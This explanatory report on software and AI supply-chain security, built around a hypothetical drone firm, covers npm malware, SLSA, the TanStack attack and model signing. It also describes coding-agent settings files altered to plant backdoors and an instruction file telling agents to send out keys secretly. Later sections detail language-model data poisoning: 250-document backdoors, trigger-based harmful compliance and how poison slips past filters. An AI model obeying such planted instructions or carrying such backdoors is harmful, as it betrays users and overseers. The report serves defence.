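Attackers have already adapted to npm's new protections. The Korea Herald's *N. Korean hackers use fake coding tools to steal company secrets* reports that version 12 of npm blocks malicious install scripts, and that the security company JFrog then found six packages whose malware waited until a program loaded them. The block would not have stopped the attack on LiteLLM either, because both malicious versions had harmful code in one of the program's ordinary files. The block is still worth having because many computers install packages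 they never run.

### The cooling-off period

Under a cooling-off period, nobody at a firm may install a new package version until it has been public for a set time, which gives other people a chance to find any malware first. In September 2026, Willison called this probably the best defence available.

In July 2025, GitHub gave Dependabot, its automatic updating tool, an option to delay updates, and several package installers now have it too. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, about 9%, had adopted a delay by the end of April 2026, usually of seven days.

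The known attacks show what different delays would achieve.

| Malicious code | Time before discovery or removal | 24-hour delay | Seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| axios | About three hours | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| XZ Utils | 34 days | Fails | Fails |
| A PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials | Over three and a half years | Fails | Fails |

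A 24-hour delay is 36 times as long as LiteLLM's exposure and eight times as long as axios's, so it would have worked even if defenders had been considerably slower. It also exceeds the longer estimate of LiteLLM's exposure. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone published malicious versions with stolen credentials. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases.

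That figure probably overstates how well the delay works, because researchers can only reconstruct attacks that somebody discovered. According to *CHASE* (2026), the last package in the table remained available for more than three years, from March 2021 to November 2024, and people downloaded it 37,100 times. An attacker who knows that most firms wait a week can also write malware that does nothing for a month.

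Delaying the installation of new versions gives defenders time to find attacks, and should remain useful as long as somebody pays for scanning. Automatic scanners can examine a release before anyone uses it, and Microsoft found the Mastra attack by watching how people published packages. Delays might still become less effective as more firms adopt them, since fewer people would install a new version early and notice something wrong. The LiteLLM attack, for example, came to light because it crashed a user's computer.

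Santos-Grueiro explains that recent versions of the installer pnpm impose a one-day delay by default but will install a newer version if no older one meets the project's requirements. If a firm sets the delay itself, pnpm applies it without this exception. The delay must also apply to every version of every package, including indirect dependencies. Otherwise an attacker can publish a harmless package, wait until it is old enough and then add malware in a later version, much as the Mastra attackers did over 18 hours.

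The main drawback of waiting to install updates is that security fixes arrive late too. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* warns that attackers now use AI to scan software updates, work out which flaw each one repaired and build an attack on that flaw without human involvement. Help Net Security reports that the evidence came from a server an attacker had left exposed. The attacker's AI agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after a fix, then wrote and launched the attack. A firm that waits seven days to install every update may therefore be exposed to such attacks for most of a week.

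The firm therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes. Attackers will try to use it, since they can easily describe a malicious release as a security update. The exception should apply only if an independent public advisory names the flaw and the version that repairs it, and a second person should compare the old and new code before anyone installs the update. Some alarms do not justify this effort. After the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, repaired two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared online that did not work.

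A short delay would make little difference to how quickly many firms install fixes, because they are already slow. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that many Java projects adopted security fixes very late even when they used Dependabot. The drone firm could reasonably wait seven days for ordinary updates and try to install urgent fixes within one day. It would have to measure whether it meets the one-day target, since the rule only enforces the seven-day wait.

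### Model files that can run code

The drone firm also downloads a general vision model and trains it further. Some model file formats can contain instructions as well as the list of numbers people tend to expect.

The best-known example is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of steps for rebuilding a saved object, and a step can call a function. A stranger can therefore write a model file that runs commands as soon as someone loads it, before they use the model. Python's documentation warns users never to load pickle data they do not trust. PyTorch, the software with which most researchers train models, saved models with pickle by default for years, so many older model files are in that format.

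Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes this danger by storing no commands for the loading program to carry out. The file lists the name, size and type of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the program copies into memory. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loading program, but would have to find one first.

Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has also loaded only numbers and a short list of harmless objects from its own files unless the user allows more. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, and in 2025 a researcher showed that a malicious file could get around it. The firm should keep PyTorch up to date and use the safer format as well.

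Scanners search a model file for commands that a model should not need. Hugging Face runs these scans on uploaded files. The scans catch careless attackers, but in February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on the site that the scanner had not flagged. A file that passes a scan still needs the next check and should still be opened on the isolated computer.

The weights may also come with a separate Python program that defines the model's structure, and this program can be malicious even if the weights file is safe. Loading software usually asks permission before running it, but a hurried engineer may agree. The firm should choose a model that needs no extra program, or review the program like any other code and pin its version.

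If the only available file is in an unsafe format, an engineer can convert it on a separate machine with no credentials and no network connection. The firm stores the converted copy on the private mirror for everyone else to use. It also records the copy's hash and the exact revision it came from, because a publisher can replace a file without changing the model's name.

Neither converting a model file nor scanning it shows how the model behaves. Conversion keeps every number the same, so if the original model ignored vehicles with a certain marker on the roof, the converted one will too. The scanner won't flag a backdoor in the weights, because it contains no forbidden command. Engineers should take the word "safe" next to a downloaded model to mean only that opening the file is unlikely to harm the computer.

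### Coding assistants

AI coding assistants increase the number of files that can run commands on a developer's computer. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy for these assistants. At the lower levels, the assistant only suggests code. From the fourth level it runs commands and installs packages, and from the fifth nobody approves each step, so a person may see the result only when the agent has finished. Jha and colleagues find that most proposed defences rely on the model's own judgement. A firm is safer with limits that still hold when that judgement is wrong.

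**Altered configuration files.** Coding agents read settings from the project folder, and some of these settings make the agent run a command when it starts. In November 2026 Google reported that a North Korean group, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, had exploited this at cryptocurrency companies. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the group tricked employees with fake recruiters and meeting pages, then got into the companies' internal code. There it changed the settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that any colleague who opened the project and started Claude Code downloaded a backdoor. The group also named its access tokens after Microsoft's Copilot assistant to avoid notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

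The attackers had access to the code before they changed the settings, so the change helped them spread through a company, not enter it. Review could have stopped the spread. The drone firm should treat every file that an agent reads as if it were code, and require a second person to approve any change to it. It should also list its access tokens and name an owner for each, so that someone can check who created the one called Copilot.

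Ordinary virus scanners offer little help because these files are valid plain text. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes an instruction file that told agents to send out passwords and keys as "maintenance" without telling the user. No scanner had flagged it after nearly two months. The researchers also found settings files that sent everything Claude Code handled through an unknown company's server. They recommend a written policy on which agent files a project may contain, automated review of those files and minimal access for the agents. They also recommend Google's own scanning product, on which they are not neutral, but the other measures do not depend on it.

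Keeping a separate machine for strangers' code matters even more with some AI editors. SC Media reports that in attacks the security company Proofpoint studied, Cursor, an AI-focused rival to Visual Studio Code, ran a project's automatic tasks without asking permission.

The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) describes a campaign in which malware looked for the developer applications on an infected computer and altered the ones the victim used most. Deleting the bad project would leave the altered applications in place, so the firm should erase such a computer and reinstall everything once investigators have copied what they need.

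**Malicious extensions.** An extension is an add-on for a code editor, and it can often read the developer's files and credentials. In the campaign SC Media describes, the malware installed an extension that restarted the malware on Mac and Linux computers whenever the victim opened the editor. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a public coding assistant extension that silently read the user's clipboard and sent the contents to a remote server. They thought it was probably not meant to cause harm, but developers often copy passwords to the clipboard.

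The defence is the same as for packages. The firm keeps a list of approved extensions, sets the editor to refuse all others, and applies the cooling-off period to updates of approved extensions. Developers will complain about this more than about a lockfile, because they choose their editors with care and a missing extension annoys them all day. The security team should answer requests for new extensions within a day or two, or developers will start writing code on their own laptops.

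**Invented package names.** Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for another developer or agent to receive the same recommendation. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code, and almost 20% of the recommended packages did not exist. When the researchers repeated the requests that had produced invented names, 43% of those names came back every time, which would let an attacker predict them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rate for current ones may be quite different.

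Checking that the package exists is no defence, because the attacker has published it. The description is not much help either. The six packages that JFrog found copied a real project's documentation and web links, and their names sounded like add-ons to it. A cooling-off period fails if the attacker registered the name months ago.

The private mirror works well here because an invented package name will not be on it, so the installation will fail. The agent can then request the package, but only a person can add it. That person starts from the website of a project they already know and follows its link to the registry, instead of searching the registry for the name the agent supplied. If the drone firm adds five new packages a week and each check takes half an hour, checking will take two and a half hours a week. Some of the requests will turn out to be for packages the firm did not need.

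## Building, signing and recording software and models

The army will install whatever the drone firm publishes, much as the firm installs other people's packages. The army will want evidence that nobody has tampered with the software or the model.

### From source code to a published update

An update to the drone's reporting program begins when a programmer writes a change and a colleague approves it. The build service fetches the approved source code and the packages listed in the lockfile, and compiles them into a single file. The firm signs that file and uploads it to the update server, where the drones find it.

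The signature lets the drones reject any file that an intruder on the update server substitutes for the real one, but it doesn't protect against tampering before the file is signed. In 2020 investigators discovered that spies, whom the US government later identified as Russian, had altered a network-management program while the American company SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

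A provenance record identifies the source revision, build procedure and build service used to produce a file. A customer can use it to reject a file that somebody compiled on a laptop or from altered source. It would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the spies interfered while the company's own build system was working from the right source.

Rebuilding the program on a clean computer and comparing hashes would have exposed the attack, but only if the build was reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always give exactly the same file. Programmers have to remove everything that varies between runs, such as the time of day or the order in which the computer lists its files. Volunteers have made more than nine in ten Debian Linux packages reproducible. A matching hash shows that the program corresponds to its source, but the source may be malicious. Anyone who rebuilt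 XZ Utils from its release file would have got the same backdoor.

### SLSA's build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for grading how well a software maker protects its builds. Its Build track defines four levels.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong revision |
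| 2 | A hosted build service that signs the record itself | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A service that isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

Suppose the drone firm builds version 4.1 of its reporting program on a level 2 service. To save time, the service keeps downloaded packages in a cache, a temporary store that all the firm's builds share. On Monday a contractor runs tests that leave an altered copy of the map-drawing package in the cache. On Thursday the release build takes that copy without checking its hash again and compiles it into version 4.1. The service then signs an accurate record of the source revision, procedure and build service, even though the software sent to the drones contains a backdoor.

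On a level 3 service, Monday's tests cannot put anything into Thursday's build, so the build uses a clean copy of the package. The service also keeps its signing key where no build step can read it. If malicious code got into the build some other way, it could not forge a record for a different file, but the service would still issue a genuine record for the file the code had corrupted.

SLSA recommends level 3 for most software releases but warns that it usually requires significant changes to the build service. A firm of 60 people would do better to rent a service that already meets level 3, though its staff would still have to adapt. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of slides for practitioners, warns that builds immediately start failing in new ways, for instance because a record is missing or a signature check fails, and suggests introducing the system one team at a time. AdaCore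 (2026), which makes programming tools for aircraft and defence software, reports that it has reached level 3, as does the software supplier Chainguard in *Proven, not promised*.

### Levels for source code

Even a perfect build service will compile a backdoor that someone has put into the source. SLSA's first stable version, in 2023, did not cover source code. In November 2025, SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, which has a separate set of levels for source code.

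According to SLSA's *Source*, level 1 requires only a version control system, which stores every revision of the code. At level 2, the system also keeps a history that nobody can rewrite and issues a signed record of who made each change and when. At level 3, it enforces the organisation's own rules, such as requiring every change to pass certain tests. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to the final version of every change, so a programmer cannot add an unreviewed edit after approval.

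The specification defines a trusted person as a human, but it lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, from review if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. The drone firm should not exempt its coding agents, which are unlikely to qualify because each takes its instructions from one engineer.

A source level also has a starting date. If the firm turned on two-person review in March, its level 4 records don't cover how it reviewed code in February. If an administrator turns the rule off and someone adds a change while it is off, the firm has to start again from a new revision.

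### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript packages for building web applications. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attack began on 10 May, when a stranger proposed a harmless-looking change to the code. An automatic check ran the stranger's code with the project's own permissions before anyone had approved it. The code left altered files in a cache that the release build also used.

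The next day the maintainers approved unrelated changes, which started the release build. The build loaded the altered files, and the malware in them stole the short-lived credential the pipeline uses to publish to npm. OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), lists 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all published between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC.

At TanStack, the attackers' malware was already inside the pipeline when a short-lived publishing credential became available, so they did not need a maintainer's password or a stored npm token. They also left the publishing procedure unchanged. Short-lived credentials, which LiteLLM had adopted in place of stored ones after its own attack, are still safer because a thief cannot keep one and use it weeks later.

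The malware stole credentials from computers that installed the packages, then published infected versions of other packages the victims maintained. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that it spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how the attack reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

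All the malicious TanStack versions had valid provenance records, which correctly identified TanStack's source repository, release procedure and build service. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) points out that, to npm, they were legitimate, signed releases.

Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, before TanStack's own staff did. It might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some of the project's tests. Both release runs therefore failed, but the packages had already been published. SLSA suggests an alert for any package published during a failed run. The drone firm should set one up because it takes little effort, but it would not catch an attacker careful enough to leave the tests working. A 24-hour cooling-off period would also have protected users.

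TanStack has since removed the unsafe type of automatic check, emptied its caches and pinned its pipeline tools.

### SLSA's reply

Several reports said the malicious packages carried valid SLSA level 3 records, which would mean that SLSA's highest build level had failed. The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. A post on SLSA's blog had already given it that rating on 11 May 2023, exactly three years before the attack.

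The reply also identifies the level 3 rules that the build service did not meet. One build could plant files in another's cache, and code inside the build could access the signing identity. A service that enforced those rules would have blocked the attackers' route. This argument is convincing, though it is based on the specification rather than a test.

It is a weaker answer to the broader complaint that valid provenance made malware look trustworthy. Few people who install a package know what SLSA level its build service has reached. Even a customer who checked for the expected source and build service would have accepted all 84 versions. SLSA concedes this and adds that no rule for judging provenance can help once an attacker's code is running inside the build.

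Level 3 would also have left other routes open. The unsafe automatic check that started the attack is outside SLSA's scope, and attackers can use the same mistake to steal other credentials. If a malicious package is already in the lockfile, a level 3 service will compile it and sign an accurate record of the build. On GitHub, projects currently reach level 3 by using a shared build procedure, so they must trust whoever controls it. SLSA's own draft for a further set of levels, *Build Env Track Basics*, says that build services attract attackers and that a fully secure one is very hard to run.

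Customers should ask for provenance, even though critics are right that it doesn't prove software is safe. The attackers of LiteLLM, axios and Mastra all published from outside the projects' normal pipelines. Customers who required a record from the normal pipeline would have rejected those versions, provided that the project usually published such records. This requirement forces attackers to get inside the pipeline, as they did at TanStack, which is harder than using a stolen password.

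Independent rebuilding addresses some of the remaining risk. Some organisations build popular packages from source on their own computers and offer the results for download. They would not have shared TanStack's cache, so their copies would have been clean. The drone firm could use such a supplier for the packages in its build pipeline, though it would have to trust the supplier's computers.

Checking thousands of packages this way is too much work for a small firm. SLSA has a format for delegating the work. A verifier examines all the records for a package and signs a one-page summary. The firm checks only the summary and trusts the verifier for the rest.

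### Signing a model and checking that it is still in use

Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so the firm can sign them like any other file. But a model usually comes with several other files, one of which may list what the model's output numbers mean. If someone edits that list so that 3 means "tractor" instead of "lorry", the drone will miscount even though the weights still match their hash.

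The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry body that hosts SLSA, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, collects the hashes in a list and signs the list. The signature goes into a separate file, so programs can load the model as before. Recipients can run the tool to check whether anyone has changed, removed or added a file.

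A company can sign with its own key or with Sigstore, a free service that issues a certificate valid for a few minutes when the signer logs in. A company that uses Sigstore doesn't have to guard a key for years, but Sigstore records each signature in a public log. A company with an army contract may not want to reveal when it finishes a model and who signed it. It can instead keep its own key in a hardware device, but it then needs a plan for replacing the key if it may have leaked, as OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates in 2026.

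Someone could still replace the model after the check. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with the approved one. Hashing a 100-megabyte drone model takes less than a second. At one gigabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 17 minutes, although several processors can share the work. They also point out that an attacker might swap the system prompt, perhaps for one that contains a backdoor's trigger, so the check should include the prompt.

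An intruder who controls the computer can make it report the correct hash while running a different model. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore like hardware to enforce the check. On the drone, a separate chip could compute the model's hash as the model loads and sign the hash with a key that the main processor cannot read.

The drone firm also compresses its model to fit on the drone, which changes the hash. Cesarano and Monperrus note that users often refer to such converted files by the original model's name. Unlike training, this kind of conversion normally gives the same result each time, so a second engineer can repeat it from the signed original and compare hashes before the firm signs the compressed version.

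When two people approve the model for release, Banerjee and Aarne would have the log record who they were, what tests the model passed and how it should behave. Cesarano and Monperrus would also record the pass mark, because someone who lowers it can get a different model released without changing the data or the weights.

None of this works for a model the firm rents over the internet, because the provider keeps the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. Many providers now offer dated versions they promise not to change, but the customer cannot check this with a hash. The drone firm can ask a rented model the same few hundred questions every week and look for changes in the answers. That would catch a large change, but probably not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the questions.

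### Why training is hard to verify

Model weights change at every step of training, so there is no approved hash to compare them with. If an intruder alters them halfway through a run, the resulting file looks like any other unfinished model. Repeating the run seldom shows whether someone altered the weights, because they usually come out slightly different even without tampering.

Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. A standard program gets 0.6000000000000001 if it adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3, but 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the differences can grow over the run. Cesarano and Monperrus add that even updating the driver, the software that operates the processor, can alter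 the numbers.

A mismatch between two training runs is therefore not evidence of tampering, and comparing hashes cannot reveal a backdoor that an attacker added on the training computers.

Small models can often be trained reproducibly, although Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible". PyTorch has a setting that makes it use only operations that give the same result each time, which usually slows training. With this setting on and the same hardware, software versions and random starting values, a run on a single processor can often be repeated exactly. The drone firm could have a second team repeat the final run on an identical machine to find out whether someone had edited the weights or added pictures outside the recorded procedure. This check would not detect poisoned pictures in the recorded dataset, because both runs would learn from them.

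Large developers train on thousands of processors and would need another method. Banerjee and Aarne discuss keeping a complete record of every training step, including the weights, data and settings, but expect storage to be a serious obstacle. A rough calculation supports this for large models. Common training methods keep about 12 bytes for each weight, including the running averages that guide the next adjustment. A drone model with 25 million weights would need 300 megabytes a step, or 30 terabytes over 100,000 steps, which fits on a few hard drives. A model with a trillion weights would need 1.2 million terabytes for the same number of steps.

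Saving only a hash at each step would take about three megabytes for either model. But a hash is useful only to someone who can recreate the weights it came from, which again requires a repeatable run. A compromise is to save a full copy of the weights every thousand steps, so that an auditor can pick a stretch at random, rerun it from one copy and check whether it produces the next. For the drone model, 100 copies would take 30 gigabytes.

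If the rerun is not exact, the auditor can only check whether the two results are close enough. This would catch gross tampering, but a backdoor might fall within the permitted difference, because it need not change how the model handles ordinary pictures. Another method uses special processors that sign a statement of what they ran, but Cesarano and Monperrus write that neither method yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

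In the meantime, they recommend separating the steps that produce identical output every time from those that don't. The drone firm can check image preparation and model conversion by comparing hashes, and concentrate its guards, logs and two-person rules on the training run between them. It should record, for that run, the hash of the dataset, the revision of the training code, the random starting values, the processor and driver versions, and the names of everyone who had access.

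### An AI bill of materials for the drone

An AI bill of materials collects these records in a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. A shortened version for the drone's vision model might contain these invented entries.

| Component | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Vehicle counter 3.2, hash 9f41c07e…, signed 14 October 2026 |
| Starting model | General vision model from a public site, exact revision, hash 52bd8e10…, safetensors format |
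| Pictures | 30,000 from the firm's own flights, 18,000 from a supplier, 2,000 from a public collection, with a hash and date for each set |
| Labels | Made by an outside contractor, instructions version 7 |
| Training | Run 118, code revision a83f20, one processor, repeatable setting on |
| Software | PyTorch and 211 other packages, as listed in the lockfile |
| Version on the drone | Compressed from 3.2, hash c6607a3b… |
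| Gaps | The supplier has not said who took 4,000 of its pictures |

The list is most useful when something in it turns out to be bad. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned pictures that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The researchers recommended withdrawing models trained on it where possible. But, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, no software linked the dataset to all the models built from it. If the drone firm's supplier reports a break-in, the firm can search its lists to find every affected model in minutes.

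The firm must also protect the lists, because an enemy could use one to choose which supplier to attack. It should give the full version to the army and publish either a shorter version or none.

The two main formats for listing software and models are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX has had entries for machine-learning models since 2023, and SPDX has had separate sections for AI and datasets since version 3.0 in 2024. Both began as formats for listing ordinary software, so a firm that already produces such lists can add its models without starting again.

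Official guidance is less settled. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand advised organisations to track where their AI data comes from, check it with hashes and sign trusted versions. Cyber-security agencies from the G7 countries set out a shared vision for AI bills of materials the same year. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of many digital products to list their software components, but it excludes products made only for defence and does not require a list of training data. The US Army considered requiring AI bills of materials, but in 2024 it turned to shorter summary cards after companies objected that the lists could reveal their intellectual property. The drone firm's customer may therefore not ask for a full list, but the firm will need one for its own investigations.

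Adoption seems to be low, though nobody has reliable figures for AI bills of materials. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research showing that provenance information on Hugging Face is often incomplete and that publishers rarely sign it. Nvidia has signed the models in its own catalogue since March 2025. Adoption is higher for ordinary software, but PyPI reports that only about 17% of uploads in 2025 came with a signed record of their origin.

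A complete list can still be false. The firm's supplier can write that its own staff took all the pictures, and the firm can hash and sign that statement without knowing whether it is true. Cesarano and Monperrus also criticise these lists for describing each component separately. If the public vision model was itself trained on another model's answers, the drone's list will show this only if the vision model's publisher disclosed it.

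### What a buyer can check

The army, or any other buyer of such a system, can go through the following questions with the maker. Some checks require access to source code or training records, which the buyer should ask for before signing the contract.

| Question | What the buyer can verify | What the buyer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Did the maker approve this file? | The signature, using a public key obtained separately from the file | That nobody stole the key or deceived the signer |
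| Did it come from the normal pipeline? | The source, procedure and build service in the provenance record | That no hostile code was running inside the build |
| Does the build service meet level 3? | Its design and any independent assessment | That its operator keeps to the design every day |
| Does the program match its source? | The hash of an independent rebuild, if the build is reproducible | That the source and the compiler are harmless |
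| Did two people approve each change? | The signed source records since the rule began | That they were really two people and read the change |
| Is the drone running the approved model? | A hash measured by separate hardware | The measuring chip and its maker |
| Did the recorded training produce these weights? | A repeated run for a small model, or sample stretches if the maker saved copies | Most of the process for a large model |
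| Is the bill of materials complete? | The software, by scanning it, and the hashes of any files the maker hands over | Where the pictures came from and who labelled them |
| Has a rented model stayed the same? | Its answers to a fixed set of questions | Its weights and its behaviour on everything else |

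## Protecting training data

Repeating a training run does not reveal poisoned pictures, so the firm has to protect its data before training starts. Much of that data comes from people the firm has never met.

### Where poisoned data gets in

| Source of data | Who could tamper with it | Is inside access needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages and code | Anyone who can publish or edit them | No |
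| Purchased data | The supplier's staff and contractors, or someone who breaks in | Yes, at the supplier |
| Human ratings | Paid raters, or users who press "thumbs up" | Yes for paid ratings, no for users' ratings |
| Data written by other models | Whoever trains or instructs the model that writes it | Usually, unless the developer downloads the data or the model |
| Recordings of agents at work | Whoever handles the recordings, or controls a website or tool the agent uses | No, if the attacker controls such a website or tool |

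Attackers have many opportunities to tamper with training data taken from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia. That would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical dataset for training language models.

To poison purchased data, an attacker has to get a job at the supplier, recruit an employee there or break in. Souly and colleagues think hostile contractors could do this, but note that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the public web.

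Developers also train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Many raters are paid and work through a supplier. Some companies also learn from ordinary users' ratings, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that attackers could use these to reward bad answers without any inside access. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. With 100,000 ratings, the attacker would need to poison about 5,000. If the company counted at most ten ratings per account, that would take about 500 accounts, although introducing a slight bias might take fewer ratings than a backdoor.

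One model can also write training examples for another. In subliminal learning, the second model picks up a trait of the first from examples unrelated to that trait. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this works only if both models come from the same base model. A developer is therefore most exposed to this effect when it trains a model on that model's own output.

### The 250-document experiment

In 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a few poisoned documents among millions of good ones would affect a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Larger models got more text, as is usual, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

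The researchers chose a harmless backdoor that was easy to measure. The model was meant to write normally until it saw a trigger phrase, and then produce gibberish. The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers also tried a more dangerous backdoor in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well the backdoor worked.

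These results are strong evidence that a dataset's size alone gives no protection. Banerjee and Aarne take them to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a language model of any size. This goes further than the experiment, because frontier models may have hundreds of times as many weights as the largest model tested. They also cite a study of 24 models that gives some support for extending the result. In that study, larger models learned harmful behaviour from a little poisoned data faster than smaller ones did.

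It is less clear that 250 documents would be enough for a subtler aim. Producing gibberish after a fixed phrase is simple to learn. To weaken only one customer's software, a coding agent would have to recognise the customer, write working code and make a plausible mistake. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant, and earlier studies of that question are inconclusive. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

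### How good would a filter have to be?

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to work out how much a filter helps. They measure text in tokens, which here means short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, rather than access tokens. They assume 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in total. Their hypothetical model has 5 trillion weights and trains on 100 trillion tokens, and its developer's filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text.

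One poisoned document in a thousand gets past this filter, so an attacker who wants 250 to get through must plant 250,000. Those 250,000 documents contain about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training text. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even an extraordinarily accurate filter would let through enough poisoned documents to compromise a model.

The filter is more effective than the tiny percentage makes it look, because the attacker now needs to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250. A program could write that many, but the attacker must also get them onto sites that the developer collects from. A strange phrase is also easier to notice in 250,000 documents than in 250.

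The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Documents to plant | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| As Banerjee and Aarne have it | 250,000 | 287 million |
| The filter catches 99% | 25,000 | 29 million |
| Documents average 1,680 tokens, as in the experiment | 250,000 | 420 million |
| A much larger model needs ten times as many documents | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion |
| The attacker knows how to get every document past the filter | 250 | 287,000 |

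Document length hardly matters, because the threshold found in the experiment is a number of documents, and the attacker has to plant that many whether they are long or short. The attacker's knowledge of the filter matters most. The calculation assumes that the filter makes mistakes at random, so every poisoned document has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. An insider who can read the filter's rules, or an outsider who can test documents against a copy of the filter, may be able to write documents that all pass. But if the attacker's documents are all alike, a filter that catches one may catch them all.

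Banerjee and Aarne also assume for simplicity that the filter never removes clean text, though they admit a real one would. If it wrongly removed 1%, the developer would lose a trillion tokens, or about 3,500 clean tokens for every poisoned one. They expect this to make the model worse. A loss spread evenly over the web might do little harm, since developers already discard a lot of text for poor quality. It would do more harm if it fell on one subject, such as articles about computer security, which a filter could easily mistake for attacks.

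### Clean data can strengthen the poison

The filter calculation also assumes that a document is either harmful or harmless whatever else is in the dataset, which Clarke and colleagues found is not always true. They fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. None of the examples contained any German. When trained on these examples alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

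One suggested explanation is that the trigger always appears with the same kind of task in the poisoned examples, so the model cannot tell which of the two the behaviour belongs to. Clean examples of that task without the trigger would let the model tell them apart.

The effect also appeared in tests of more harmful behaviour and of images. In one test, the share of harmful or hostile answers under a particular instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7% after the researchers replaced most of the poisoned examples with clean ones. In another, a small program for recognising handwritten digits learned to misread digits that carried a small mark. It misread 9.8% of the marked digits when trained without the extra clean digits, and 60.5% when trained with them. This test is the closest to the drone's vision model, though a picture of a road is much more complicated than a digit.

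Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, using poisoned data they made themselves, and did not test the first, general stage of a language model's training. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and it usually disappeared when the clean data was unrelated. The German backdoor also needed about 500 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data.

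Even so, the finding undermines the precaution of testing new training data in isolation. The drone firm might train a trial model on a new batch of pictures from its supplier, see nothing wrong and accept the batch. It should also test a trial model trained on the new batch mixed with the pictures it already has. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

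### Recordings of agents at work

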